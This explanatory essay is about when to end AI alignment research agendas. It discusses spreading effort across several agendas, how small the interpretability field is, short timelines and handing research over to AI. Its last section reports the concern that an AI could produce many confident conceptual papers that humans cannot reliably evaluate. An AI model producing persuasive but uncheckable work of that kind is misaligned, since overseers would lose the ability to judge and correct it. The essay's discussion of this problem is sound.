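A mistaken decision to kill an agenda does less harm if it ends only one group's work, because others may keep pursuing the idea, as chemists did with Prout's. Pursuing varied agendas also raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If seven agendas each had the 10% chance of success that Christiano gives ARC, and their outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 52%. The outcomes are not fully independent, since several agendas assume that future systems will resemble today's language models and could all fail if that assumption is wrong.

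Both sides in interpretability say they want a mixture of approaches. DeepMind calls reverse-engineering one bet among several, and a reader of Gao's post welcomed OpenAI and Google DeepMind trying different things. They disagree about which approach the next researcher should take. DeepMind favours pragmatic work because curiosity-driven work already attracts plenty of people, but it admits it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

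*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the pragmatic approach has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff. In a field this small, a line of theoretical work may depend on one team, and a criterion that makes sense for that team could end the idea for everyone. A funder can reduce the damage by paying the departing team to write up what it tried and why it stopped, so that others can pick the work up later. Spreading effort across agendas doesn't help with the harder decision of when to move money from one to another. Funders still need criteria for that, because if every agenda keeps its share forever, they can use variety as an excuse for never judging any of them.

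### When there may not be time

Prout's idea took a century, and the HHMI study followed its scientists for more than a decade. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives special weight to research that would help if very powerful AI arrives in two to five years. If these timelines are right, much of the historical case for patience does not apply to alignment research, and Soares's argument for ending MIRI's private programme does.

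Short timelines do not favour quick results in every case, though. Gao worried that advanced systems will differ from current ones, and a quick result that holds only for today's models may be worthless by the time people need it. Another of his readers counted an agenda as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. If AI systems soon do much of the research, they might do ten years of human work in two, and a slow agenda that people keep going now could be ready for those systems to take over.

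That hope is much stronger for experiments than for theory. Carlsmith expects empirical alignment research to be easier to hand over to AI because people can check the results. He is more worried about conceptual research, where an AI could produce a hundred confident papers and nobody would have a reliable way to pick out the good ones, though he hopes that automated experiments would improve the methods for judging conceptual work. A team that is counting on AI to finish a conceptual agenda therefore needs standards sooner than any other team. Before the hand-over, it has to describe what good work on its problem would look like and show that outsiders can use the description to tell good work from bad.
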